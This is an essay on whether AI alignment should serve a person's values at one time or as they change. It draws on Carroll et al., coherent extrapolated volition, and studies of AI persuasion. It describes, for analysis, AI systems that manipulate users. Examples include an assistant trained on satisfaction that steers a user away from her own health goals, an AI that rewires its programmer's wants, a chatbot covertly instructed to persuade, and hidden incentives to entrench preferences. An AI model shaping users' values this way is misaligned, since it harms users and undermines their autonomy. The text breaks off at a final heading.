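# Whose values should an AI serve when a person changes: the person at a fixed time or the person as they become?

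## What is the choice between a person's values at one time and the person as they change?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Usually, people rate or compare an AI's outputs, and developers fit a model to those judgements to learn what people want. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the model scores highly. This method assumes that there is one set of wants to learn. But people change their minds, their tastes and occasionally their deepest commitments, and an AI that talks to someone every day may be one of the causes. Anyone who builds an AI to serve a person's values therefore has to decide whether it should serve the values the person holds at one time or follow those values as they change.

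*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot both follow her original instructions and respect her current choice.

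They then change the story. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it sets her original wishes aside and supports her in eating badly, and Alice ends up content. Her contentment is real, so a satisfaction survey would show nothing wrong, yet the Alice who first asked for help might have found the outcome horrifying. When Alice changes her own mind, the assistant's problem resembles a dispute between two people, and there is a large literature on combining different people's wishes. But that literature mostly does not address the added difficulty here, which is that the assistant helped to determine who Alice became.

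Alice is the assistant's *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts. Its *value target* is the standard of success its builders give it for acting on her behalf. Suppose that Alice set a rule against fast food in January and asks for fast food in June. A *snapshot target* is based on the person's values at one reference time and doesn't change afterwards. If that time is January, the assistant refuses. An *evolving target* changes as the person's values change, so the assistant places the order. The choice of January is arbitrary, and a developer who took the snapshot when Alice made her June request would commit the assistant to fast food permanently.

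Until June the two assistants behave identically, so a developer could easily choose between them without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods make this choice implicitly. A recommender system that trains on clicks scores each recommendation by the user's reaction at that moment. On one reading, a system that first learns a model of the user's preferences and then optimises against it keeps serving the user as they were when it learned the model.

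### One phrase, two readings

"Do what Alice wants" can mean two things. A developer can find out what Alice wants on a given day, record the answer and have the assistant work from that record, or the assistant can find out afresh every morning. An order to hang the president's portrait in the post office is ambiguous in the same way. One clerk might hang the portrait of whoever holds office when the order arrives and consider the job done, while another might replace the portrait after each election.

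An assistant that evaluates the phrase once can still behave differently from day to day. If Alice wants in January to have dinners that suit her mood each day, an assistant using a January snapshot will vary her dinners as her mood changes. Alice's actual request was instead to discount what she would want in a weaker moment that she foresaw. In both cases, the snapshot includes her view of how the assistant should treat later versions of her. Preferences about one's own preferences, including how they may change, are called *meta-preferences*. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, regard them as necessary to any account of when it is ethical to change what people want.

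In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, illustrates the contrast between the readings with two imaginary calculators. Someone presses 2, + and 3 on each. The first is an ordinary calculator, meant to answer "What is 2 + 3?", and it can get the answer wrong. The second is meant to answer "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?", so any number it displays is correct. An AI instructed only to bring about whatever its programmer will want at the time resembles the second calculator.

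The comparison only partly fits an evolving target. Most of what shapes Alice between January and June has nothing to do with her assistant, so her June wishes are largely an independent check on its work. That check weakens as the assistant gains influence over her. The answer to a fixed question can also change. Yudkowsky allows that moral arguments can alter what a person values for its own sake, and even what the person accepts as a moral argument, as long as these changes all grow out of a particular starting point.

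### When to consult the person, and how far to correct them

People often confuse the question of which date's values to serve with the separate question of *extrapolation*, which means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, time or reflection than they have. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page in an online reference work on alignment, explains extrapolation with the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator when there is only lemonade. A sensible helper brings the lemonade, assuming the friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. The page describes three ways to extrapolate further: imagining the person with more facts, with more arguments considered, or with a better understanding of themselves, perhaps along with more self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar notion,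 Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences", which are the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, well informed, calm and free of errors in reasoning.

An AI could take Alice at her word or extrapolate from her values, and either approach leaves open which date to use. The AI could rely on Alice as she was in January, or start again each day from Alice as she is then.

| | Take Alice's views as they stand | Extrapolate Alice's views |
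|---|---|---|
| **Snapshot target (January)** | Refuse the June order, because in January she asked the assistant to refuse. | Work out what the Alice of January would have asked for had she known everything relevant, and keep to that. |
| **Evolving target** | Place the June order, because in June she asks for it. | Work out each day what that day's Alice would ask for if she were calm and well informed, and do that. |

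What Alice would want after a year's thought is easily confused with what she will want in a year, because reflection takes time. The year of thought is hypothetical. It starts from Alice as she is and contains only what the extrapolation puts into it, while the actual year contains advertising, illness, new friends and the assistant itself. Arbital makes the same point about whole civilisations, arguing that an AI can't replace extrapolation with a prediction of what people will believe in a thousand years. The AI would affect the outcome, and even without its help people might have damaged their own minds by then.

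Extrapolation can make the date matter less. If Alice in January and Alice in June differ only in what they know, then giving both the same facts brings them into agreement. If they differ in what they care about, the same facts may leave them as far apart as before. Readers of *Morality as Fixed Computation* raised this almost at once in the comments. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a judgment about what a fully informed person would want also needs a time attached: when someone's preferences change, did they mean something different by "should" before the change, or were they mistaken at one of the two times? Another commenter, Tom McCabe, asked whether an AI should extrapolate from humanity once, when it first starts running, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes. (Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal he had in mind, would have a very advanced AI do what people's extrapolated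 wishes agree on.)

The two questions also affect each other. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for idealising someone, such as rational reflection, full information and freedom from pressure, are meta-preferences that not everyone shares. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Alice trusted her calm judgment in January but by June thinks she is most herself at a noisy table, she has changed her view of which version of her to idealise. The designer who hoped to avoid picking a date by extrapolating must still pick one, because the method of extrapolation Alice would accept depends on when she is asked.

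### Four histories behind one request

Alice's June request could have quite different causes, and not all of them involve a change in her values.

Alice's preferences may change because she has learned something. Suppose new tests show that her illness has nothing to do with diet. She wants to be well as much as she did in January, but the rule about food no longer helps. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), call this derived change. In their example, a person has no preference between two lottery tickets until they learn that the left-hand one is the winner. They then strongly prefer it, though they wanted a winning ticket all along. An assistant that serves a snapshot of Alice's January values can handle derived change if the snapshot includes her reason for the rule. If it includes only the rule's wording, the assistant will keep refusing her fast food after she has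 no reason to avoid it.

Alice may instead just be tired and hungry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eating behaviour varies with blood sugar, and it is plausible to treat such bodily effects as "visceral preferences" within the general theory of preference. This creates a problem for an evolving target, because Alice would then have different preferences before and after dinner. Designers would have to decide how long a state must last before the assistant follows it. They could instead describe Alice as having one stable preference, to eat when hungry and stop when full. On either description, I doubt anyone would say that eating dinner had changed her values.

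The choice is hardest when Alice has come to care about something different for its own sake. Perhaps a long life mattered most to her in January, but by June she ranks long dinners with friends above it, and no new fact explains the change. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental when no other preference grounds or justifies it, and a change fundamental when at least one such preference alters, appears or disappears. News can cause such a change without justifying it. In one of their examples, a sociable person receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses the taste for company. The person has not concluded from the letter that parties are less enjoyable than they seemed. So if Alice changed after reading something, she may have done more than update her beliefs.

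Some economists have denied that fundamental change happens at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are stable and the same for everyone. They held that a heroin user has a constant taste for euphoria, but past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so the user takes more. They likewise explained changing fashions by a constant wish for social distinction. If they were right, the date of a snapshot would matter much less, because better information would close most of the gap between January and June. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that heroin interferes with the nervous system, where preferences reside, so it would be odd if it left every basic preference unchanged. They add that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant can be as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace. Their reply seems a good reason to believe that fundamental change occurs, but it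 helps less in classifying a particular case. A person can value democracy both for its own sake and because they think it reduces corruption, and may not know which reason matters more to them.

Alice may also not have changed, and the assistant may have misread her. Perhaps she meant to stop the nightly takeaways and never minded an occasional burger. An assistant with a January snapshot can keep correcting mistakes like this for years, changing its behavior as it learns more about what she valued in January. An AI that keeps learning about a person therefore does not necessarily have an evolving target.

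These histories can look alike from outside. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should align with people's latest moral judgments, earlier ones or some combination when those judgments differ over time. The answer depends on why they differ. Later judgments have a strong claim if they reflect better-formed preferences, and a weaker one if people had stopped deliberating over all the information in front of them.

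The formal model in Carroll and colleagues does not distinguish between new beliefs, passing moods and new commitments. All of them count as changes in a person's cognitive state, meaning everything in the mind that affects how they evaluate an outcome. Under the model, the AI already knows how the person evaluates things in every state and how those evaluations change, so it cannot misread the person. The conflict between earlier and later evaluations still remains, which is fairly strong evidence that measuring Alice's wishes better would not settle which of them to serve.

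### Manipulation and lock-in

An AI that serves a person's values as they change might manipulate the person, because it can succeed by changing what they want. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, an AI instructed to "Do what I want" alters its programmer to want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. Serving the person's values at a fixed time risks *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can any longer revise the values, or the behaviour serving them, even for good reasons. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who instruct a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle, but also warns that "not every change is an improvement". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises both worries. It holds that a snapshot of a person's values may misrepresent their longer-term commitments, and that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect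 people's agency from systems that shape what people come to want. A single system might both manipulate people and entrench their current values. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make users' preferences more predictable, and in doing so reinforce the views those users already hold.

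## How much do people's values change, and how much do AI systems change them?

The choice between a snapshot target and an evolving one matters only if people's values change. The worry about manipulation also depends on whether an AI can change what a person wants. Researchers have tested both premises, but mostly by measuring things other than values: beliefs about facts, attitudes towards policies, preferences between two options and moral verdicts on particular cases. What psychologists call "basic values" are more general. They are how important a person considers aims such as achievement, security or caring for others across many situations. Beliefs, attitudes, preferences, verdicts and basic values can change separately. For example, new test results changed Alice's beliefs about her diet but not her wish to be well.

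### Change without AI

People often reverse their moral verdicts when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports an experiment in which participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, twice each, and shuffled the order of the facts so that participants would not recognise the pairs. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

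To explain these reversals, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. The 196 people with steadier answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Another 153 people gave unsteady answers and also shifted their weights considerably between sessions. This looks more like noise, but some of them may have been judging each case on its merits without trying to be consistent. The researchers conclude that a record of choices cannot show why someone changed, and that alignment methods also need people's reasons. Without those reasons, an AI that serves a person's evolving values would follow some changes that mean nothing, and an AI that serves the values recorded in a single session would preserve some answers that the person would have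 reversed a few days later.

AI models trained on the answers also made more errors about people who were unsteady in both respects than about people who were steady in both. The gap was 5 to 16 percentage points, depending on the type of model. For the unsteady group, a model trained on one session also tended to do worse on sessions further from it, in three tests out of four. Purely random answers would make a model wrong at a constant rate, so the way these people chose was probably drifting, whether through reflection or boredom.

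Two weeks is a short time to look for a change in values. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) looked at decades, surveying more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Participants reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, predicted how much they would change in the next ten, or did both. The researchers compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, and so on up the age range (Live Science, *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years*). Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. They also overpaid for future chances to indulge their current preferences. If people do underestimate how much they will change, Alice in January is a poor judge of how long a January snapshot of her values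 will suit her.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the result relies on people's memories of themselves rather than data on actual change. The objection is a good one, because if 28-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 18, the 18-year-olds' modest predictions of change could be about right. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people expect than of how much they change.

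There is other evidence that people change over decades, though little of it concerns an individual's basic values. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies that followed people through adulthood and found systematic changes in personality, consistent with growing self-control and more attention to the long term. It also cites international surveys in which values differ between generations. But personality traits are not values, and generations can differ without anyone changing, because younger people replace older ones. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews literature which finds that a person's ranking of basic values usually changes slowly, over years. Deliberate efforts can speed this up. The paper cites a review of 25 experiments that tried to shift the values people report, using exercises that didn't require AI, such as asking people to think of reasons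 for a particular value. The effects were small to medium, and after one 30-minute exercise researchers could still detect a shift four weeks later.

### Beliefs and political attitudes

Most trials of AI persuasion concern people's beliefs or the policies they support, rather than their values. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an analysis of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers often call a shift of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.)

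Conversation seems to be an important part of AI's effect on attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports trials in which UK adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. Compared with reading a static AI-written message, the conversation shifted their agreement with a political opinion 41% more with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three percentage points.

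The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation about it. In the first two experiments, the AI moved ratings about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, while debaters moved them 8 points further before the researchers coached them. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to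 charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes moved further when persuaders made more checkable factual claims. This relationship accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups of persuaders. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters they had coached. These results suggest that much of the shift was derived change, with participants adjusting their attitudes to new beliefs about the policies. The experiments did not measure participants' values, though, so this is an inference.

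Derived change can also be harmful. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. If false claims had changed a person's attitude, an assistant with an evolving target would serve the new attitude, while an assistant that extrapolated might correct the falsehoods and arrive back near the person's earlier view.

In all these experiments, people took part in a conversation set up for the AI to argue for something. Velez and colleagues instead tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot, had participants use it for four weeks before the trial, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of two versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other had no such instructions, and at the end some of its users had a single conversation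 in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month would shift by about 1 percentage point in the first case and 21 in the second. The hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. But even for the participants it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. Participants also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

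Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their trial is good evidence against one route to influence, in which a company slips arguments about a policy into unrelated conversations. It is much weaker evidence about an assistant like Alice's. Few people talk to a chatbot about basic income, but Alice talks to hers about food every day, so the assistant doesn't have to bring the subject up. An earlier test with the same participants supports this distinction. The researchers paid them to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes in that group moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and most of the shift remained three weeks later.

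### Preferences and moral verdicts

An AI can change people's preferences even when no one has instructed it to persuade them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their answer, each person was randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Across two experiments with a final sample of 944 people, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

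Some of this may be derived change too, since participants rated the AI as considerably more supportive after the conversation than they had expected. Because the researchers had asked for the new preference straight after the conversation, they also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 people were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can compare kinds of conversation but can't show how preferences would have changed over a month without AI.

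Personalisation may matter too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Those whose model drew on their earlier conversations or on a survey about them came to differ from users of an ordinary model in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Like the preference for AI support, these are changes in how people relate to AI, and they may not affect people's wider aims.

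Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and had neutral conversations with another chatbot for four more. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Where it argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition did not change significantly.

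The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so ratings that drifted back there by chance would look like persuasion. People do reverse moral verdicts fairly often, as the kidney experiment showed, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings, so it is safer to say that it lasted. They measured verdicts on the scenarios the participants had discussed, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. If people had become more lenient in general, one might expect them to want milder punishments too, but the punishments they wanted did not change significantly in the leniency condition.

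### Basic values

Rahman and colleagues measured the basic values of 200 US adults, who were given three real dilemmas in turn, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current one. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and did not name any values in their instructions.

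People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, roughly what earlier experimenters achieved when they tried to change people's values. It came mainly from people rating aims such as achievement and power as more important. They did not report caring much less about others. Talking also took a few minutes longer than reading, so the extra time for thought may explain some of the difference. The shift had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, in a session that typically took about half an hour.

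So the conversations changed which values were prominent in people's minds for a few minutes, but there is no sign that they changed anyone's lasting priorities. A brief shift can still matter if the person makes a decision while it lasts. It can also mislead an AI that tries to serve a person's values as they change. If Alice's assistant waits until the end of a long conversation to ask what she values, her answer may reflect the effect of the conversation. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values beforehand, independently of the AI, or again after a delay.

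A change in how people hold their opinions may last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial with 400 participants in which conversations with an AI raised intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, by 0.41 standard deviations relative to a control group. The effect had not detectably shrunk 14 days later. Humility is a trait rather than a value, but people with more of it may be quicker to reconsider their values.

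### Users who hand over their judgment

Unlike trials, where researchers choose the conditions, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations. One category covered people who hand their moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking whether they are a good person or whether a partner is abusive, and then accepting its answer. Another covered people who hand over decisions and actions, such as what to write to someone they are dating.

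Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were more common, especially on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Users who let the AI make moral judgments for them had nearly always asked for its verdict, and they rarely argued with it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones received more approval than average. Their share also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

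These figures measure the opportunity for influence and don't show that anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case of a distorted value judgment. That last result is only weak reassurance, because the method could detect a distortion only if the user showed some sign of it in the same conversation, and a person whose values have gradually moved may never notice the change.

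### The missing long-run comparison

None of these studies tracked basic values over months in people who used an AI and in similar people who did not. The ten-month follow-up concerned attitudes after separate, short conversations, and the eight-week trial concerned a single policy. The studies therefore leave open the most important question, which is whether an effect that fades after one conversation would accumulate over years of daily conversations. Rahman and colleagues call for repeated-use studies for this reason.

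Studies need a comparison group because people change anyway. If researchers only surveyed Alice at 30 and again at 35, they would attribute to her assistant any changes caused by five years of ordinary life. But people who don't use AI are becoming harder to find, as Teng and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at an estimated 900 million, and those who remain may differ from users in other ways. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to assistants that behave differently, as Velez and colleagues did. That would show the effect of one design relative to another, but it would miss any influence that all the assistants share. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on basic values, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction, so comparing the three only with each other would have shown no difference.

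## Does coherent extrapolated volition fix a date?

Nobody yet knows how much years of daily conversation with an AI would change a person's values, so a designer might look for a value target that works however large the change is. The best-known candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. It concerns humanity as a whole but starts from individuals, so its treatment of time applies to Alice too.

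To extrapolate a person's wishes, or "volition", the AI starts from a detailed model of their present mind. It estimates what would happen if that mind gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for fifty years. The AI does this for everyone, accounts for how the modelled people would affect each other, and acts where their wishes agree strongly enough.

### A starting point in the present

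So far this is a snapshot target with extensive extrapolation. Yudkowsky proposes that programmers start from the billions of people "as they exist today". He argues that an AI cannot begin with a wiser version of someone, because it needs that person's own idea of wisdom to work out what the wiser version would be like. The AI can work out how the present person would define wisdom if they knew more, then use that improved definition in the next round. According to Arbital, the starting group excludes the dead because "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that others can agree on. If the extrapolated wishes of the living favour including the dead, the AI can include them later.

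Even if the calendar date is settled, someone has to judge which minds are ready to serve as starting points, because people are at very different stages of life on any date. Yudkowsky worried that a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become a human adult, so an AI that extrapolated the baby alone might develop it into something its parents would find appalling. He thought humanity might require such minds to mature first, much as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before deciding what to become next.

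Other parts of the proposal give weight to who people become. Where part of humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made and the AI cannot predict, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait. Actual people then make the choice at a later date, and their extrapolated volition may change as they change.

The AI also has to act on regret before anyone feels it. Yudkowsky's rule is that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He was thinking of practices like slavery, which seemed normal to many people at the time. He wanted the AI to find today's equivalents by working out what people would come to condemn.

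This is circular because the AI must predict the future to choose its actions, and those actions are among the main causes of that future. Suppose it predicts that people in 2050 will regret some practice, and bans it today. People who grow up under the ban may turn out differently and regret the ban instead. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difficulty, writing that he was still working on the order in which the AI should evaluate things to avoid an infinite recursion.

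Yudkowsky also expected the procedure to be temporary. He called it an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would want. The AI might then replace itself with a legislature or a constitution, or shut down. The starting population could choose a successor that follows later generations year by year, which would be an evolving target, or one that binds them. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor would include a bill of rights, and that the bill of rights might hold forever, even if people later changed their minds.

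Because so much depends on this first handover, he wanted the initial procedure to avoid irreversible steps. That is why he didn't give each person a separate AI-extrapolated wish from the start. A collective procedure could replace itself with an individual one, but separate individuals couldn't rewrite the rules governing how their wishes interact.

Tom McCabe asked about recalibrating in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation* and said he couldn't find the answer in the 2004 paper. The most plausible reading is that the date of the first consultation is fixed, and the people consulted on that date determine whether there will be others. Later people have a say where the AI is waiting for their decisions or where the successor procedure gives them one, but their authority still comes from the people alive at the start.

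### How far ahead the AI may look

Yudkowsky describes three ways an extrapolation can become a poor guide. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI may be able to predict only a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The friend who asked for orange juice would accept lemonade on learning that there was no juice, so the distance is short. A medium-distance conclusion would seem obvious to the person only after long education and argument. A long-distance conclusion would be incomprehensible to the person as they are now.

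Looking further ahead can therefore reveal errors that people can't see yet, but it also makes the prediction less reliable and harder for them to recognise as their own. Yudkowsky's response was to let distant future selves forbid things more readily than they command them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. He asks for less certainty and less agreement to rule out a narrow outcome because this takes less influence over the world than steering everyone into one. Likewise, if Alice's distant future self cared intensely about long dinners, she could stop the assistant from helping present-day Alice cut off her friends, but could not have it fill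 every evening with dinner parties.

The distinction between forbidding and commanding is weaker for a very powerful AI, because distant selves who can forbid enough alternatives in effect command whatever remains. Yudkowsky also downgraded these rules in the same essay. He decided that they belonged in a description of a pleasant world to live in, and should be part of the initial procedure only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to replace. Requiring broad agreement for every large change would protect the programmers' first attempt, including its mistakes. The special power of distant selves to forbid is therefore optional in the proposal. He was firmer that when spread and muddle become too great, an AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

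### Should the past have a veto?

Programmers might reasonably want to see where the extrapolation leads before they set the AI irrevocably in motion. Yudkowsky asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he suggests that even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He expects that something in the far future would horrify people today too, however well things go, because improvement will involve changes they don't yet understand.

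The example shows that horror doesn't prove a mistake, but not that horror is worthless as evidence. The visitors from 1800 would also have been horrified by the genocides of the twentieth century, and rightly so. A person looking ahead may have no easy way to tell which of their reactions are prejudice.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. The Judge could not request changes, such as the same future without interracial marriage. Yudkowsky thought that programmers had no right to steer the outcome but could always decline to start the process. He left open whether the design would need a Judge, and said that setting one up safely would be difficult.

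In Arbital's example, the battle-loving ancient Greeks build such an AI. If they look at the result, they may be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths, and override it. If they refuse to look, they may miss a design flaw that turns the world into paperclips. One suggested safeguard is to put the Judge in a room with explosives that go off if the Judge rejects the outcome, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust it. Arbital also describes a different check, in which the AI extrapolates the project's contributors and lets their extrapolated versions vote the outcome for everyone up or down. This seems to handle the 1800 problem better, because a prejudice that would not survive more knowledge and argument could no longer block the outcome. It is a worse safeguard against faulty extrapolation, since the same fault could affect both the outcome and the vote.

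### "Right" as a fixed standard

Yudkowsky's later theory of what moral words mean ties the proposal more closely to a starting point. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he argues that "right" names a fixed set of questions to ask about a situation, rather than whatever a person currently wants. The questions include whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many more. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might kill them, but killing them would not become right, because the questions would be the same.

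These questions include the arguments that would persuade him if he heard them, so his present opinions about what is right can be wrong by his own standard. An AI would have to examine his brain to discover that standard, but could not make an outcome right by altering it. This removes the incentive to manipulate him into wanting iron atoms.

Philosophers have compared this view to *rigid designation*, in which a word picks out the same thing in every possible situation, including situations where people use the word differently. Yudkowsky mentions the comparison in *By Which It May Be Judged* and says he doesn't see his view that way. The comparison still captures what matters for Alice, which is that drugging her in March doesn't change what "right" refers to when she speaks in January.

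But she can make the same argument in June, after taking the murder pill. She can use "right" for her new standard and say, with the same logic, that an antidote would not make killing wrong, so the theory seems to privilege whoever is speaking. One commenter on *Morality as Fixed Computation* objected that nobody can show one such standard to be more correct than another without relying on one of them. Toby Ord agreed and said that people commonly call this position moral relativism.

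Yudkowsky accepts that morality has no foundation outside humanity. He argues that people have to judge with the minds they have, and would still have to decide whether to obey if a great light in the sky told them to kill babies. This is a good reply to someone who thinks morality must be either written into the universe or worthless, but it is less useful to a designer who has to choose a date. "Judge by your present standard" may mean one thing when Alice says it in January and another when she says it in June. Arbital's later statement of the theory makes this dependence on time explicit by defining rightness for a given person "speaking at a given point in time".

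McCabe tested the theory with a case in which outside powers reprogram all of humanity to enjoy murder, both as killers and as victims. Should an AI serve people's earlier values and change them back, or accept the new ones? One commenter favoured changing them back and said he would not take moral arguments from people who enjoy murder seriously. McCabe asked whether a time traveller from 1800 would be entitled to dismiss modern arguments against slavery in the same way.

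Yudkowsky's answer depends on how the change happens. People make moral progress if they change in ways that their starting standard allows, such as by learning facts, but an AI that reprograms them against their will harms them. Ord then asked whether two good changes would together make a bad one if the second standard is acceptable by the first, and the third by the second, but the third isn't acceptable by the first. Yudkowsky replied that the overall change was progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation.

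On this view, the starting point need not approve of where people end up, as long as each step is acceptable to them when they take it. That deals with the visitors from 1800, but it gives great power to whoever arranges the steps. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust even an AI that used only true facts to persuade him. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could search a huge number of possible sequences of arguments, and that different orders might lead the same person to different conclusions. He tentatively proposed having the AI consider all the orders and see how far the results agree.

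### Would the Romans end up where we are?

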